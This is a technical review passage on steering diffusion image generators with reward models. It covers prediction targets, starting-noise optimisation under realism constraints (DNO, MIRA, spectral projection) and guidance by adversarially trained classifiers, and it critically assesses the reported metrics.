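Lee and Lee also guided the models towards four painting styles, using a loss on CLIP features, and made 400 images per setting. They measured style distance with a different CLIP model and used an ordinary classifier to test whether the original subject was still recognisable. The table pairs settings with nearly equal style distance.

| Model | Predicts | Style distance | Subject recognised | Style distance, stronger | Subject recognised |
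|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JiT-H | Clean image | 5.48 | 80.0% | 5.35 | 63.5% |
| SiT | Velocity | 5.49 | 85.0% | 5.32 | 71.3% |
| PixelFlow | Velocity | 5.56 | 77.0% | 5.34 | 65.5% |
| DiT | Noise | 5.51 | 78.5% | 5.30 | 1.5% |

DiT collapses under strong guidance, but it's unclear how suddenly because the sweep has no setting between the two shown. The results for velocity and clean-image prediction are the reverse of what the theory predicts. SiT preserves the subject better than JiT-H at both distances, and PixelFlow roughly ties with it. Each percentage has a standard error of about two points, so SiT's lead is suggestive at best. JiT-H does better only at the extreme, keeping 49.5% at a distance of 5.26, compared with 38.3% for SiT at 5.25.

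Lee and Lee are more favourable partly because they compare models at the same guidance strength. At strength 4, JiT-H keeps 87% and SiT keeps 71%, but JiT-H also picks up much less of the style (5.60 against 5.32, where lower means more style).

In the restoration tests, working on pixels seems to matter more than the prediction target. For removing blur, the best LPIPS (lower is closer to the original) was 0.228 for JiT-H, 0.253 for PixelFlow, 0.340 for SiT and 0.377 for DiT. For enlarging images, it was 0.189, 0.204, 0.299 and 0.368, respectively. PixelFlow and SiT both predict velocity, but the gap between them is several times the gap between PixelFlow and JiT-H, which both work on pixels.

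### Is it really the prediction target?

Lee and Lee acknowledge that their models differ in architecture and operating space, that all the image experiments use 256×256 pixels, and that no single comparison perfectly isolates the effect of the prediction target. They base their conclusion on five controls that all support it.

The cleanest comparison on real images is between DiT and SiT, which share a design, a size and an autoencoder, although their samplers differ. At equal accuracy, SiT's Child FID is 3.4 points lower, though 1.2 points of that gap existed before guidance. SiT also doesn't collapse in style transfer. This is reasonable evidence that models that predict velocity are safer to guide than models that predict noise.

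The case for predicting the clean image rather than velocity is weaker. The toy experiment is fully controlled but has the problems described above. PixelFlow differs from JiT in more than its prediction target, since it generates each image in four stages of increasing resolution, and it never reached JiT's accuracy. JiT-B, with 131 million parameters, had a best Child FID of 31.3, against 34.4 for SiT and 36.7 for DiT, which have 675 million each. Model size therefore can't explain JiT-B's better score, but working in pixel space could. The models ranked in the same order with two other guidance methods and on 34 butterfly species, but those tests used the same pretrained models, which still differed in the same ways.

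Lee and Lee answer that the architectural differences result from the prediction target, because noise prediction doesn't work in pixel space and so has to be done on compressed codes. Li and He's FID of 372 supports this for large patches. Gagneux and colleagues found that the better target depends on the network. On tiny photographs, a transformer with small patches had an FID of 12.2 when predicting velocity and 19.2 when predicting the clean image. With the largest patches, the FID was 322 for velocity and 79 for the clean image. Their U-Nets did better with velocity even on 128×128 faces, with an FID of 5.6 against 23.0. They didn't test guidance. *HyperDiT* (2026), which proposes another pixel-space transformer, also argues that velocity is the easier target. Lee and Lee list ADM-G, an older U-Net that predicts noise directly in pixel space with an FID of 4.59, but leave it out of their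 guidance results.

A cleaner test would guide models that differ almost only in their prediction target, and it looks feasible at 64×64. Lee and Lee did not retrain JiT to predict velocity or noise because the resulting models don't work at 256×256. At 64×64, however, Li and He trained the same design with all three targets and got FIDs of 3.55 for the clean image, 3.46 for velocity and 3.63 for noise. Nobody seems to have published this test or an independent replication of the guidance results.

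## Optimising the starting noise under a realism constraint

The methods so far change the image while the sampler is denoising it. Noise optimisation leaves the sampler unchanged and adjusts the random noise it uses. A sampler with a fixed number of steps is a function $M$ that turns a noise vector $z$ into a finished image $M(z)$. The user draws $z$ at random, then repeatedly generates the image and moves $z$ a little along the gradient of the reward $r(M(z))$. The reward model scores a finished image, so the method doesn't need the clean-image shortcut, but every gradient step requires a complete generation.

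The starting noise is drawn from a standard Gaussian, whereas nobody can write down the distribution of half-denoised images. *InitNO* (2024) gives this as its reason for adjusting only the starting noise. The hope is that if the noise $z$ still looks like a Gaussian sample after optimisation, the image will still look like an ordinary output of the model. However, it is hard to define what a Gaussian sample with thousands of numbers looks like.

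### Checking the norm

Stable Diffusion 1.5 starts from a vector of 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 random numbers. As with the noisy shell, the norm of this vector is nearly constant, at about $\sqrt{16{,}384}=128$ with a standard deviation of only 0.71, so almost every sample falls between 125 and 131. (*Aligning Latent Geometry for Spherical Flow Matching in Image Generation* (2026) gives the mean as about $\sqrt{d-1/2}$ for $d$ numbers, here 127.998.) The all-zero vector has the highest probability density, but so little volume lies near it that random sampling almost never lands there. *Norm-guided latent space exploration for text-to-image generation* (2023) shows that Stable Diffusion's images get worse as the norm moves away from 128.

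Rescaling any vector to length 128 gives it the correct norm, even if it looks nothing like random noise. A vector of 16,384 ones has a norm of exactly 128, and so does one that alternates between +1 and −1, but in practice a random number generator would never produce either.

Less obvious departures also pass a check on the norm. Suppose an optimiser moves a typical $z$ by 10 units in a fixed direction perpendicular to $z$. The new norm is $\sqrt{128^2+10^2}=128.39$, a change of about half a standard deviation. Yet the chance that a random sample reaches 10 units along a direction chosen in advance is about $10^{-23}$. An optimiser that keeps moving in one direction can therefore reach noise that sampling would almost never produce, while barely changing the norm.

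### The probability penalty in direct noise optimisation

Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, test more than the norm of the noise. Their method, DNO, optimises the starting noise together with the fresh noise that the sampler adds at each of its 50 steps, which is about 50 times as many numbers as the starting noise alone. They found that this raises the reward faster than optimising only the starting noise. They attribute off-manifold hacking to noise from low-probability regions, where the denoiser is unreliable. They do not address on-manifold hacking, which they attribute to shortcuts in the reward model.

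The penalty works as follows.

1. Cut $z$ into $m$ short vectors $z_i$ of $k$ numbers each. The default is $k=2$.
2. Measure the length of their average, $M_1=\|\frac1m\sum z_i\|$, and the distance of their covariance from the identity, $M_2=\|\frac1m\sum z_iz_i^\top-I\|$. Both should be near zero.
3. Bound the probability that genuine noise would deviate this far. For the average, the bound is $p_1=\min\{1,\,2e^{-mM_1^2/2k}\}$, and a similar formula gives $p_2$ for the covariance.
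4. Add $\gamma(\log p_1+\log p_2)$ to the reward, averaged over random reorderings of $z$, where $\gamma$ sets the strength.

For the starting noise alone, $m$ is 8,192. If $z$ is all ones, every pair is (1, 1), so $M_1^2=2$ and $p_1=2e^{-4096}$. The penalty is very large even though $z$ has the ideal norm. The alternating vector consists of pairs (1, −1) and gets the same result in its original order.

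The random reorderings undo part of this. Tang and colleagues use them because Gaussian noise is equally probable in any order, which they expect to make the test more robust. But a reordered alternating vector looks like a series of coin flips, with an average near zero and a covariance near the identity, so it passes. An average over all reorderings depends only on which values $z$ contains, not on their order, so sorting a genuine noise sample from smallest to largest would leave the penalty unchanged. Code that also tests the original order would catch such patterns, but the published formula averages only over random orders.

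Tang and colleagues first tested the penalty with rewards that contradict the prompt. Optimising brightness for the prompt "black duck" produced a white duck after 50 gradient steps. The penalty slowed the optimisation slightly and kept the images closer to their prompts throughout. In pairs of images with almost the same reward, the one made without the penalty was more likely to show an animal of the wrong colour. The experiment provides little evidence about realism, though, because a white duck is a realistic picture and the measures used (CLIP similarity and a similar score) test the fit to the prompt.

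Unpenalised noise became implausible much more slowly with reward models trained on human judgements, so the penalty mattered less. It still helped when the target was the Aesthetic Score, a network's prediction of how people would rate an image's visual appeal. The penalty stopped two other preference scores from falling without noticeably slowing the optimisation.

The average Aesthetic Score rose from 5.37 to 5.75 after one minute of optimisation per image, to 7.20 after three minutes and to 8.59 after about five. Generating random images for ten minutes and keeping the best gave 6.53. LGD-MC, a guidance method also used as a baseline for MPGD, reached at most 5.34, no better than an unguided model. Tang and colleagues conclude that a guidance method can't estimate the gradient of such a complex reward without generating the whole image.

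### MIRA's argument against constraining the noise

In *MIRA*, Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue that no constraint on the noise is enough to prevent reward hacking. They describe reward hacking as a shift in the distribution of output images, in which noise optimisation makes the diffusion model produce images unlike those the reward model was trained on. When prompted for a fly, DNO produced an image with a high Aesthetic Score but no fly.

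The proof uses a one-dimensional model of sampling, $x_{t-1}=\theta x_t+\epsilon_t$, in which $\theta$ stands in for the network's weights. Two starting noise values, $z_1$ and $z_2$, give two output distributions. With many steps and $|\theta|>1$, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between these distributions is close to $(z_1-z_2)^2(\theta^2-1)/(2\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of $\epsilon_t$. A large enough $\theta$ can therefore turn a tiny change in the starting noise into a large change in the output distribution.

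This argument doesn't fully apply to DNO. For any one trained model, $\theta$ is fixed, so keeping the noise close does limit the shift, though perhaps weakly. DNO also requires only that the noise remain typical, not that it stay close to where it started, and two typical noise vectors can legitimately give very different images. The 10-unit step above seems a better argument for the same conclusion, because any practical test of noise checks a limited number of statistics, while $z$ can move in 16,384 directions.

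MIRA minimises

$$-r(x_0)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[p(x_0\mid z)\,\|\,p(x_0\mid z_0)\big]$$

where $x_0$ is the finished image, $z_0$ is the original noise and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Nobody can compute this divergence for real images, so Zhai and colleagues replace it with a surrogate. Like the argument for DPAC, theirs starts from the divergence between whole sampling paths, which is never smaller. Each sampling step draws $x_t$ from a Gaussian with mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$, whose score is $s=-(x_t-\mu_t)/\sigma_t^2$. The log-density of a step is then $-\sigma_t^2\|s\|^2/2$ plus a constant, and summing the steps gives, up to a factor of ½,

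$$\sum_t\sigma_t^2\Big(\|s(x_t\mid z_0)\|^2-\|s(x_t\mid z)\|^2\Big)$$

This sum probably doesn't measure the shift. The sampler forms $x_t$ by adding $\sigma_t$ times a noise vector to $\mu_t$, so $\sigma_t^2\|s\|^2$ is the squared length of that noise vector. Read literally, the surrogate is a norm check on the injected noise, the kind of constraint that Zhai and colleagues reject. If the code uses the diffusion network's own score instead, the surrogate compares the lengths of predicted noise vectors. In both cases the algorithm computes the total for $z_0$ once and then holds it constant, so the penalty pushes the total for $z$ upwards, past the original value if it can. The surrogate can then become negative, which a true KL divergence can't. Zhai and colleagues report small negative values and attribute them to sampling variance.

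A correct KL penalty might not be enough either, since in fine-tuning such penalties have only delayed hacking.

### What MIRA gained and gave up

The main experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 45 prompts that each name an animal. Each score in the table comes from a run that optimised that reward, and the time is per image.

| Method | Aesthetic | HPSv2 | Brightness | Darkness | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
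| No optimisation | 5.367 | 0.278 | −0.123 | 0.087 | 0.04 |
| Best of 50 random images | 6.111 | 0.321 | 0.105 | 0.353 | 1.64 |
| DNO | 9.044 | 0.287 | 0.945 | 1.044 | 5 |
| MIRA | 5.646 | 0.285 | 0.805 | 0.894 | 5 |

On brightness and darkness, MIRA kept about 85% of DNO's gain. On the Aesthetic Score it kept 8%, and generating 50 ordinary images and picking the best scored higher than MIRA and took a third as long. The best of 50 also beat both methods on HPSv2, a network trained to predict which of several images people prefer.

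People nevertheless preferred MIRA's images. Zhai and colleagues showed 100 volunteers pairs of images optimised for the Aesthetic Score and asked which they would rather get, weighing faithfulness to the prompt against looks. MIRA won 80.30% of the comparisons with DNO, counting answers of "neither" or "both" as half a win. MIRA's images also matched their prompts better, with a CLIP score of 25.96 against 22.96. On CMMD, a measure of the distance between two sets of images, MIRA's outputs were 0.063 from ordinary Stable Diffusion images and DNO's were 0.281.

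This is convincing evidence that DNO was hacking the Aesthetic Score, since it raised the score by 3.7 points but people liked its pictures much less than MIRA's. It is weaker evidence for MIRA's penalty. An image that has barely changed is bound to stay close to the original distribution, and stopping DNO early would have had a similar effect. In DNO's own tests, the score passed 5.75 after a minute. Zhai and colleagues mention that early stopping gives better prompt fit and lower reward, but they didn't compare the two methods at the same reward.

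The volunteers also didn't compare MIRA with unoptimised images, but Zhai and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judge that comparison. GPT-4o preferred MIRA's images to unoptimised ones for 60% of the 45 prompts, and preferred DNO's images to unoptimised ones for 42%. With 45 prompts, each share has a standard error of about 7 points, so MIRA's advantage over no optimisation is uncertain. The instructions to GPT-4o also favoured soft lighting and warned against overly vibrant colours and extreme sharpening, which are typical results of DNO.

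On SDXL, a larger model, people preferred MIRA to DNO in 55.75% of comparisons, with HPSv2 as the reward and 50 prompts. On SDXL-Turbo, which generates an image in one step, they preferred MIRA to ReNO, which penalises starting noise with the wrong norm, in 63.35% of comparisons. Zhai and colleagues don't report the rewards reached on either model, so we can't tell whether the preference for MIRA came with a lower reward.

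### Projecting the gradient onto white noise

Hwang and Sung (2026), in *Gradient Preconditioning for Efficient and Reliable Reward-Guided Generation*, return to constraining the noise, with a much stricter test. White noise contains all frequencies in equal strength on average, while any regular pattern concentrates its energy in a few. They take the Fourier transform of the noise vector, which for FLUX has 65,536 numbers, and keep the 32,768 complex coefficients that are independent. They divide these into blocks of 16 neighbouring frequencies and require two things of the magnitudes $|y_j|$ in every block:

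$$\sum_j|y_j|=\tfrac{\sqrt\pi}{2}\cdot16\approx14.2,\qquad \sum_j|y_j|^2=16$$

These are the average values for Gaussian noise. The second sum also fixes the norm of the vector, and together the two sums limit each coefficient's squared magnitude to at most 7.18. The alternating vector has all its energy at one frequency, so it would need a coefficient with a squared magnitude of 32,768.

In one pass, the projection finds the nearest vector that satisfies all 4,096 constraints. It keeps each coefficient's phase and adjusts the magnitudes within each block by subtracting a threshold, setting negative results to zero and rescaling. This takes 0.04% of the running time. The projection barely changes genuine noise, and in a million samples the cosine similarity between the noise and its projection was at least 0.988.

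The main novelty is to project the reward gradient too, so that every update itself resembles white noise. Hwang and Sung describe the noise vector as free to leave the set, but their experiments also project that vector after each update. (The first version of the paper, *Projected Gradient Ascent for Efficient Reward-Guided Updates with One-Step Generative Models*, from February 2026, presented the method as constrained optimisation of the noise.)

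The constraints do not restrict the phases, so in principle they allow unrealistic noise. If every coefficient had phase zero, the vector would still meet every constraint exactly, but the first of its 65,536 numbers would be about 227 and would account for nearly 80% of its squared length. The largest value in a genuine sample is around 4. The experiments give no sign that optimisation produces such vectors.

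### Reward, quality and speed

The main test optimised the Aesthetic Score on FLUX-schnell, a one-step model, for 200 iterations. PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward are other preference models that were not used in the optimisation. MPGR, an earlier method, penalises deviations in a similar frequency test instead of enforcing the test.

| Method | Aesthetic (target) | PickScore | HPSv2 | ImageReward | Seconds |
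|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 5.993 | 0.2192 | 0.2958 | 0.8299 | – |
| No constraint | 7.007 | 0.2129 | 0.2679 | 0.4076 | – |
| DNO's penalty | 7.024 | 0.2183 | 0.2861 | 0.6997 | 255.4 |
| MPGR | 7.133 | 0.2195 | 0.2922 | 0.7538 | 235.5 |
| Projected gradient only | 8.647 | 0.2176 | 0.2894 | 0.7678 | – |
| Projected gradient and noise | 8.908 | 0.2203 | 0.2986 | 0.8548 | 232.2 |

Without a constraint, the target score rose while the other three fell, which is the usual sign of reward hacking. With both projections, the target score rose almost three times as much, and the other scores ended slightly above their starting values. The method reached 7.120 after 60 iterations (69.7 seconds), about the same as MPGR after 235.5 seconds. The claim that it needs 30% of MPGR's time comes from this comparison.

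Realism constraints don't usually raise the reward, as this one does. The projection probably makes the optimisation more efficient as well as safer, so the comparison at 200 iterations mixes the two effects. Retuning the penalties didn't close the gap, as none of the three methods passed 7.23 at any of four strengths. How tight the constraint is also matters. When Hwang and Sung treated all the frequencies as one block, the target score fell to 7.88 and HPSv2 to 0.262, well below its value without optimisation.

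The held-out scores are not fully independent. All three networks learned from human preferences, and Zhai and colleagues note that HPSv2 and PickScore use the same type of image network. A shared bias, such as the one towards vivid colours described earlier, could raise all the scores together. In a larger test with 1,000 prompts and PickScore as the target, PickScore rose from 0.227 to 0.266 and HPSv2 from 0.286 to 0.315, while the Aesthetic Score fell from 5.71 to 5.62.

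Hwang and Sung computed FID between sets of 1,125 generated images, but didn't measure realism against photographs or run a human study. The FID was 14.5 between two unoptimised sets, and 26.8 between the optimised set and the unoptimised set that started from the same noise. Variety didn't fall, and the Vendi score (higher is more varied) was 6.97 for the optimised set and 6.42 for the unoptimised one. They interpret the larger FID as genuine improvement, but by Zhai and colleagues' definition it is a shift in the output distribution, which could equally be reward hacking.

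A later method, *NoiseTilt* (2026), requires each statistic to fall within a confidence interval instead of equalling its average, because real noise doesn't match its averages exactly in every block. It extends the approach beyond one-step models by constraining the fresh noise that a multi-step sampler adds.

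## Guidance by an adversarially trained classifier

The methods so far leave the reward model unchanged and limit how its gradient can alter the image. Another approach is to change the reward model so that only visible changes to the image can raise its score much. Developers usually do this for classifiers through adversarial training, in which they repeatedly alter images to fool the network and train it to classify them correctly anyway.

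### Training against an attack

Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that give a low average loss $L$ on training images $x$ with labels $y$. Adversarial training, as Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) formulate it in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, is a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\Big]$$

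The inner maximisation finds the perturbation $\delta$, of length at most $\varepsilon$, that raises the classifier's loss the most. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights so that the loss is low even under this perturbation. In practice, each training step does the following.

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and move the image a little way along it. If the total change is now longer than $\varepsilon$, shrink it back to that length. Repeat a few times.
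2. Update the weights on the attacked image, using its true label.

The attack in the first step, projected gradient descent, only approximates the maximum. If it found the exact maximum, then by Danskin's theorem the second step would move the weights in a direction that lowers the worst-case loss.

For a small $\varepsilon$, moving a distance $\varepsilon$ along the gradient raises the loss by about $\varepsilon$ times the gradient's length. The training objective is then roughly $L+\varepsilon\|\nabla_x L\|$, so adversarial training penalises large gradients in every direction, both tangent and normal to the data manifold.

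### Gradients that look like the target

Adversarial training also changes how a classifier's gradients look. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, plotted the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel for networks trained on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and a subset of ImageNet. The plots for ordinary networks looked like noise, while those for adversarially trained networks followed edges and other features that a person would use to recognize the image. Researchers now call gradients that follow such features perceptually aligned.

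Tsipras and colleagues then followed the gradients much further than any attack used in training. On the ImageNet subset, the robust networks had trained against changes of length 1, and the test allowed changes of length 40. Following an ordinary network's gradients produced a noisy copy of the picture, while following a robust network's gradients often produced something that looked like a different class. They judged this by eye and called the gradient experiments exploratory.

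In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used an adversarially trained classifier to generate images. They drew a starting image, a blur of plausible colours, from a Gaussian fitted to the photographs of one class. They then changed the image by gradient steps to raise a robust ResNet-50's score for that class. This produced recognisable pictures of the class without a generative model. An ordinary ResNet-50 had produced nothing recognisable in Shen and colleagues' similar test.

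On ImageNet, the samples beat BigGAN, then the best generator, on Inception Score (259.0 against 233.1) but did far worse on FID (36.0 against 7.4). Inception Score is high when a standard classifier recognises each image with confidence and the images cover many classes. Santurkar and colleagues explain the mismatch between the two scores by saying that their samples are essentially adversarial examples, which often fool networks other than the one that produced them. So even gradients that look right to a person can produce images that inflate another network's score.

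Robust gradients can also change the wrong features of an image. When Santurkar and colleagues trained some robust classifiers only to tell horses from zebras, the gradients changed the background instead of the animal. The classifiers could do this easy task without learning about the animal, and adversarial training doesn't require them to.

### Why the gradients improve

Srinivas and colleagues base their account on off-manifold robustness, which means that a network's output responds less to random changes off the data manifold than to random changes along it. They prove that, for very small random changes, the off-manifold share of the output's squared response equals the off-manifold share of the gradient's squared length. Both shares are 9/10 in the two-pixel example. A network is therefore robust off the manifold exactly when its gradient is nearly tangent to it.

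It is less obvious why adversarial training should produce this, since the attack doesn't know where the manifold is and may move the image in any direction. Srinivas and colleagues answer with a simpler relative of adversarial training, a penalty $\lambda$ on the squared length of the gradient. The two-pixel example shows the idea. Let the gradient be $(a,b)$, and suppose that fitting the data requires $a=1$ and costs $\frac12(a-1)^2$ otherwise. The vertical component $b$ has no effect on the fit. Training then minimises

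$$\tfrac12(a-1)^2+\lambda(a^2+b^2)$$

and the minimum is at $a=1/(1+2\lambda)$ and $b=0$. With $\lambda=0.1$, the gradient becomes (0.83, 0). The penalty treats both directions alike, but only the horizontal one has the data to resist it.

With $\lambda=5$, the gradient becomes (0.09, 0), and the network hardly responds to anything. Srinivas and colleagues found this pattern when they trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with increasing amounts of robustness, using a gradient penalty, a smoothness penalty and training on noisy images. At first, the networks became less sensitive only to off-manifold changes. Beyond some point, they also became less sensitive to on-manifold changes, and accuracy dropped steeply. Measured by LPIPS, the networks' gradients most resembled the score of a diffusion model at an intermediate level of robustness. Adversarial training on ImageNet at 64×64 pixels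 gave the same peak, so a reward model can be too robust to guide well.

A classifier gradient's resemblance to the diffusion model's score is an imperfect test of how well the classifier guides, because the score combines the classifier's ideal gradient with a general pull towards realistic images, which a guided diffusion model already has. Srinivas and colleagues call the score a proxy, chosen because nobody has an ideal classifier to compare with. They also say they cannot rigorously explain why robust training leads to off-manifold robustness, since the penalty argument assumes that the tangent and normal parts of the network can vary independently.

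The link between robustness and perceptually aligned gradients seems to hold in both directions. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) trained classifiers directly to have aligned gradients, without the usual adversarial attacks, and the classifiers became substantially more robust.

An ideal classifier's gradient should also ignore parts of the picture that carry no information about the class. Srinivas and colleagues tested this by adding a letter "A" to images of handwritten digits. An ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for a robust network. But this protects only against details unrelated to the label. If most photographs of a bird species show it on snow, then snow is evidence for the species, and even an ideal classifier's gradient can push the image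 toward snow.

### An argument about arbitrary gradients

In *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022) argue for replacing the ordinary classifier in diffusion guidance. Part of their argument is a proof, first published by Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, that training does not determine a classifier's gradients.

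A classifier computes a number $z_i(x)$, called a logit, for each class $i$ and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function. Now add the same function $g(x)$ to every logit:

$$\frac{e^{z_y+g}}{\sum_j e^{z_j+g}}=\frac{e^{g}\,e^{z_y}}{e^{g}\sum_j e^{z_j}}=\frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}=p(y\mid x)$$

Adding the same differentiable function $g$ of the input to every logit changes each logit's gradient by $\nabla g$ but leaves the probabilities, loss and accuracy the same. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect on VGG19, an image classifier. The change badly distorted heatmaps computed from the logits but did not affect those computed from the probabilities.

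Classifier guidance uses the second kind of gradient, that of the log-probability:

$$\nabla\log p(y\mid x)=\nabla z_y-\sum_j p(j\mid x)\,\nabla z_j$$

Adding $\nabla g$ to every logit's gradient leaves the gradient of $\log p(y\mid x)$ unchanged. Because the probabilities sum to 1, $\nabla g$ is added once in the first term and subtracted once in the second. The proof thus applies to guidance with a raw logit, but not to the guidance that Kawar and colleagues study. The change doesn't affect adversarial training either, though they argue that it would because the attack depends on the gradients. The attack follows the gradient of the loss, $-\log p(y\mid x)$, so it takes exactly the same steps as before.

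A weaker argument for adversarial training does hold. The ordinary loss depends on the classifier's values at the training images and only indirectly on its slopes between them. Suppose the log-probability has a useless slope of 1 in some normal direction. Noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ typically moves a training image by $\sigma$ in that direction. Near the end of sampling, at $\sigma=0.01$, this changes the log-probability by about 0.01, too little to affect training noticeably. An attack of length 0.5 changes it by up to 0.5. At the start of sampling, where $\sigma$ is about 1, the noise changes the classifier's output more than the attack does. If the classifier is roughly linear over these distances, adversarial training should therefore make the most difference in the later steps.

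### A robust classifier for noisy images

Kawar and colleagues used classifier guidance, which needs a classifier trained on noisy images, so they trained a robust one of their own on ImageNet at 128×128 pixels:

1. Mix a training image with a random amount of noise, as in training a diffusion model.
2. Attack the noisy image with up to seven gradient steps of length 0.083, keeping the total change within 0.5.
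3. Stop the attack as soon as the classifier gives a wrong answer.
4. Update the classifier on the attacked image with its true label.

A 128×128 colour image has 49,152 numbers, so a change of length 0.5 spread evenly alters each by about 0.002. Stopping the attack early matters because heavily noised images are hard to classify even without an attack, and the full attack would be too strong for the classifier at the start of training. Images the classifier already gets wrong also receive no attack, so at the highest noise levels, where hardly anything is recognisable, the training must be close to ordinary training on noisy images.

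They then generated 50,000 images with a published diffusion model, using no guidance, the published ordinary classifier, or their robust one.

| Guidance | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.91 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Ordinary classifier | 2.97 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Robust classifier | 2.85 | 0.82 | 0.56 |

Nearly all of the improvement in FID comes from using a classifier, and adversarial training adds 0.12, about 4% of the total. The diffusion model also receives the class label as an input, so the classifier only sharpens a picture that is already of the right class. Reward guidance usually has to steer towards something the model isn't given as an input. The experiment didn't test this harder case.

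Each classifier ran at the guidance strength that gave it the best FID, which was 1 for the robust classifier and 0.5 for the ordinary one. The difference could simply mean that adversarial training makes gradients shorter. It also explains the lower recall, because stronger guidance always reduces variety. At equal strength, the robust classifier does at least as well on both measures:

| Strength | Ordinary: precision | Ordinary: recall | Robust: precision | Robust: recall |
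|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.89 | 0.39 |

At a recall of 0.56, the robust classifier has a precision of 0.82, while interpolating between the first two rows gives about 0.785 for the ordinary one. This gain of three or four points is better evidence for the method than the FID, because it doesn't depend on how the guidance strengths compare.

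Kawar and colleagues don't report the reward, meaning how confident either classifier, or an independent one, was that the guided images showed the target class. We therefore can't tell whether the robust classifier gives more realistic images at the same confidence or only because its images reach lower confidence. The two classifiers share an architecture, but other researchers trained the ordinary one, so the training runs may have differed in more than the use of adversarial attacks.

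On CIFAR-10, Kawar and colleagues trained both classifiers themselves. The best FID was 7.58 with the robust classifier, 7.62 with the ordinary one and 7.67 without guidance. They had chosen the robust classifier's settings from 15 combinations of attack type, attack size and number of attack steps. At one fixed guidance strength, these combinations gave FIDs from 7.60 to 7.67, and 12 of them beat the ordinary classifier's 7.65. Robust training therefore seems to help, but the improvement is about as small as the differences between attack settings.

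The human survey is more persuasive. People compared 200 pairs of images, each pair made from the same random noise and class label, and judged which image was more realistic and better aligned with the description. Of 5,018 answers, 40.4% favoured the robust classifier, 32.4% favoured the ordinary one and the rest indicated no difference. Among people who chose a side, the majority preferred the robust classifier's image in 123 pairs (61.5%) and the ordinary classifier's in 63 (31.5%), a far larger gap than chance would produce.

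The survey used guidance strength 1 for the robust classifier and 0.5 for the ordinary one. Stronger guidance tends to make individual pictures clearer but reduce the variety among them, and people who see one pair at a time can't notice the lost variety. The survey question also combined realism with fit to the label, so we can't tell from the answers which of the two improved. In a few cases the ordinary classifier's picture was better, mostly in its lighting, saturation or focus.

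### Fixing the length of the update

A later experiment suggests that much of the FID gain is possible without adversarial training. Ordinary classifier guidance multiplies the gradient by the variance of the noise that the sampler adds at that step, which shrinks towards zero as the image is denoised. In *GeoGuide* (WACV 2025), Poleski, Tabor and Spurek found that the updates become negligible long before sampling ends. Switching ordinary guidance off after the first 30% of steps made little visible difference.

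Their method rescales every update to the same length. For an image of $D$ numbers and $T$ sampling steps, the update is

$$A_t=\frac{\sqrt D}{T}\,\frac{\nabla p(y\mid x_t)}{\|\nabla p(y\mid x_t)\|}$$

times a strength $s$. At 256×256 pixels with 250 steps and $s=0.15$, each update has a length of 0.27. They tested the rule with the ordinary classifier and with the robust one, on the 128×128 model from the earlier experiment.

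| Guidance | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 2.97 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Robust classifier | 2.85 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Ordinary classifier, fixed length | 2.83 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Robust classifier, fixed length | 2.81 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

With the ordinary classifier, fixing the gradient's length alone matches adversarial training on FID, and it raises recall instead of lowering it. Adding the robust classifier then improves FID by only 0.02. Since rescaling keeps the gradient's direction, this suggests that the robust classifier's advantage did not come mainly from better directions. But an FID of about 2.8 may be close to the best this diffusion model can do, which would hide any remaining advantage.

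Guidance matters more when the diffusion model isn't given the class. In that setting, at 256×256 pixels, the fixed length lowered the ordinary classifier's FID from 12.00 to 7.32. Poleski and colleagues expected the robust classifier to help more there but had no trained weights to test it.

They justify strong late updates by claiming that the classifier's gradient becomes tangent to the data manifold as the image becomes less noisy. They don't test this claim, and the theorem by Melamed and colleagues gives reason to doubt it for an ordinary classifier. Their evidence for strong late updates is that FID got worse when the updates shrank with the noise level, from 7.32 to 7.47 without class labels and from 4.06 to 4.78 with them.

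FID may be too lenient a measure here. It uses features from an Inception network trained on ImageNet's classes, as the guiding classifier was, so late updates that make the class easier for the classifier to recognise may also improve FID. Kawar and colleagues cite the same suspicion about classifier guidance in general, and Poleski and colleagues ran no human survey. Huang and colleagues also got artefacts from late guidance with preference scorers, which is further evidence against strong late updates.

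### Borrowing directions from a robust classifier

Sometimes the user wants to keep a particular ordinary classifier. In *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022) wanted to explain such a classifier's decisions by changing a photograph just enough to change the predicted class. They add noise to the photograph up to the halfway point of the diffusion process, then denoise it with guidance towards the new class and a penalty on its distance from the original.

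Guiding with Swin, an accurate ordinary classifier, hardly changed the photographs. In one example, Swin classified a barely altered picture of a ladybug as a weevil with 99% confidence. The classifier scored the clean-image estimate, and its gradient passed back through the denoiser, so the denoiser's Jacobian did not prevent the hacking here.

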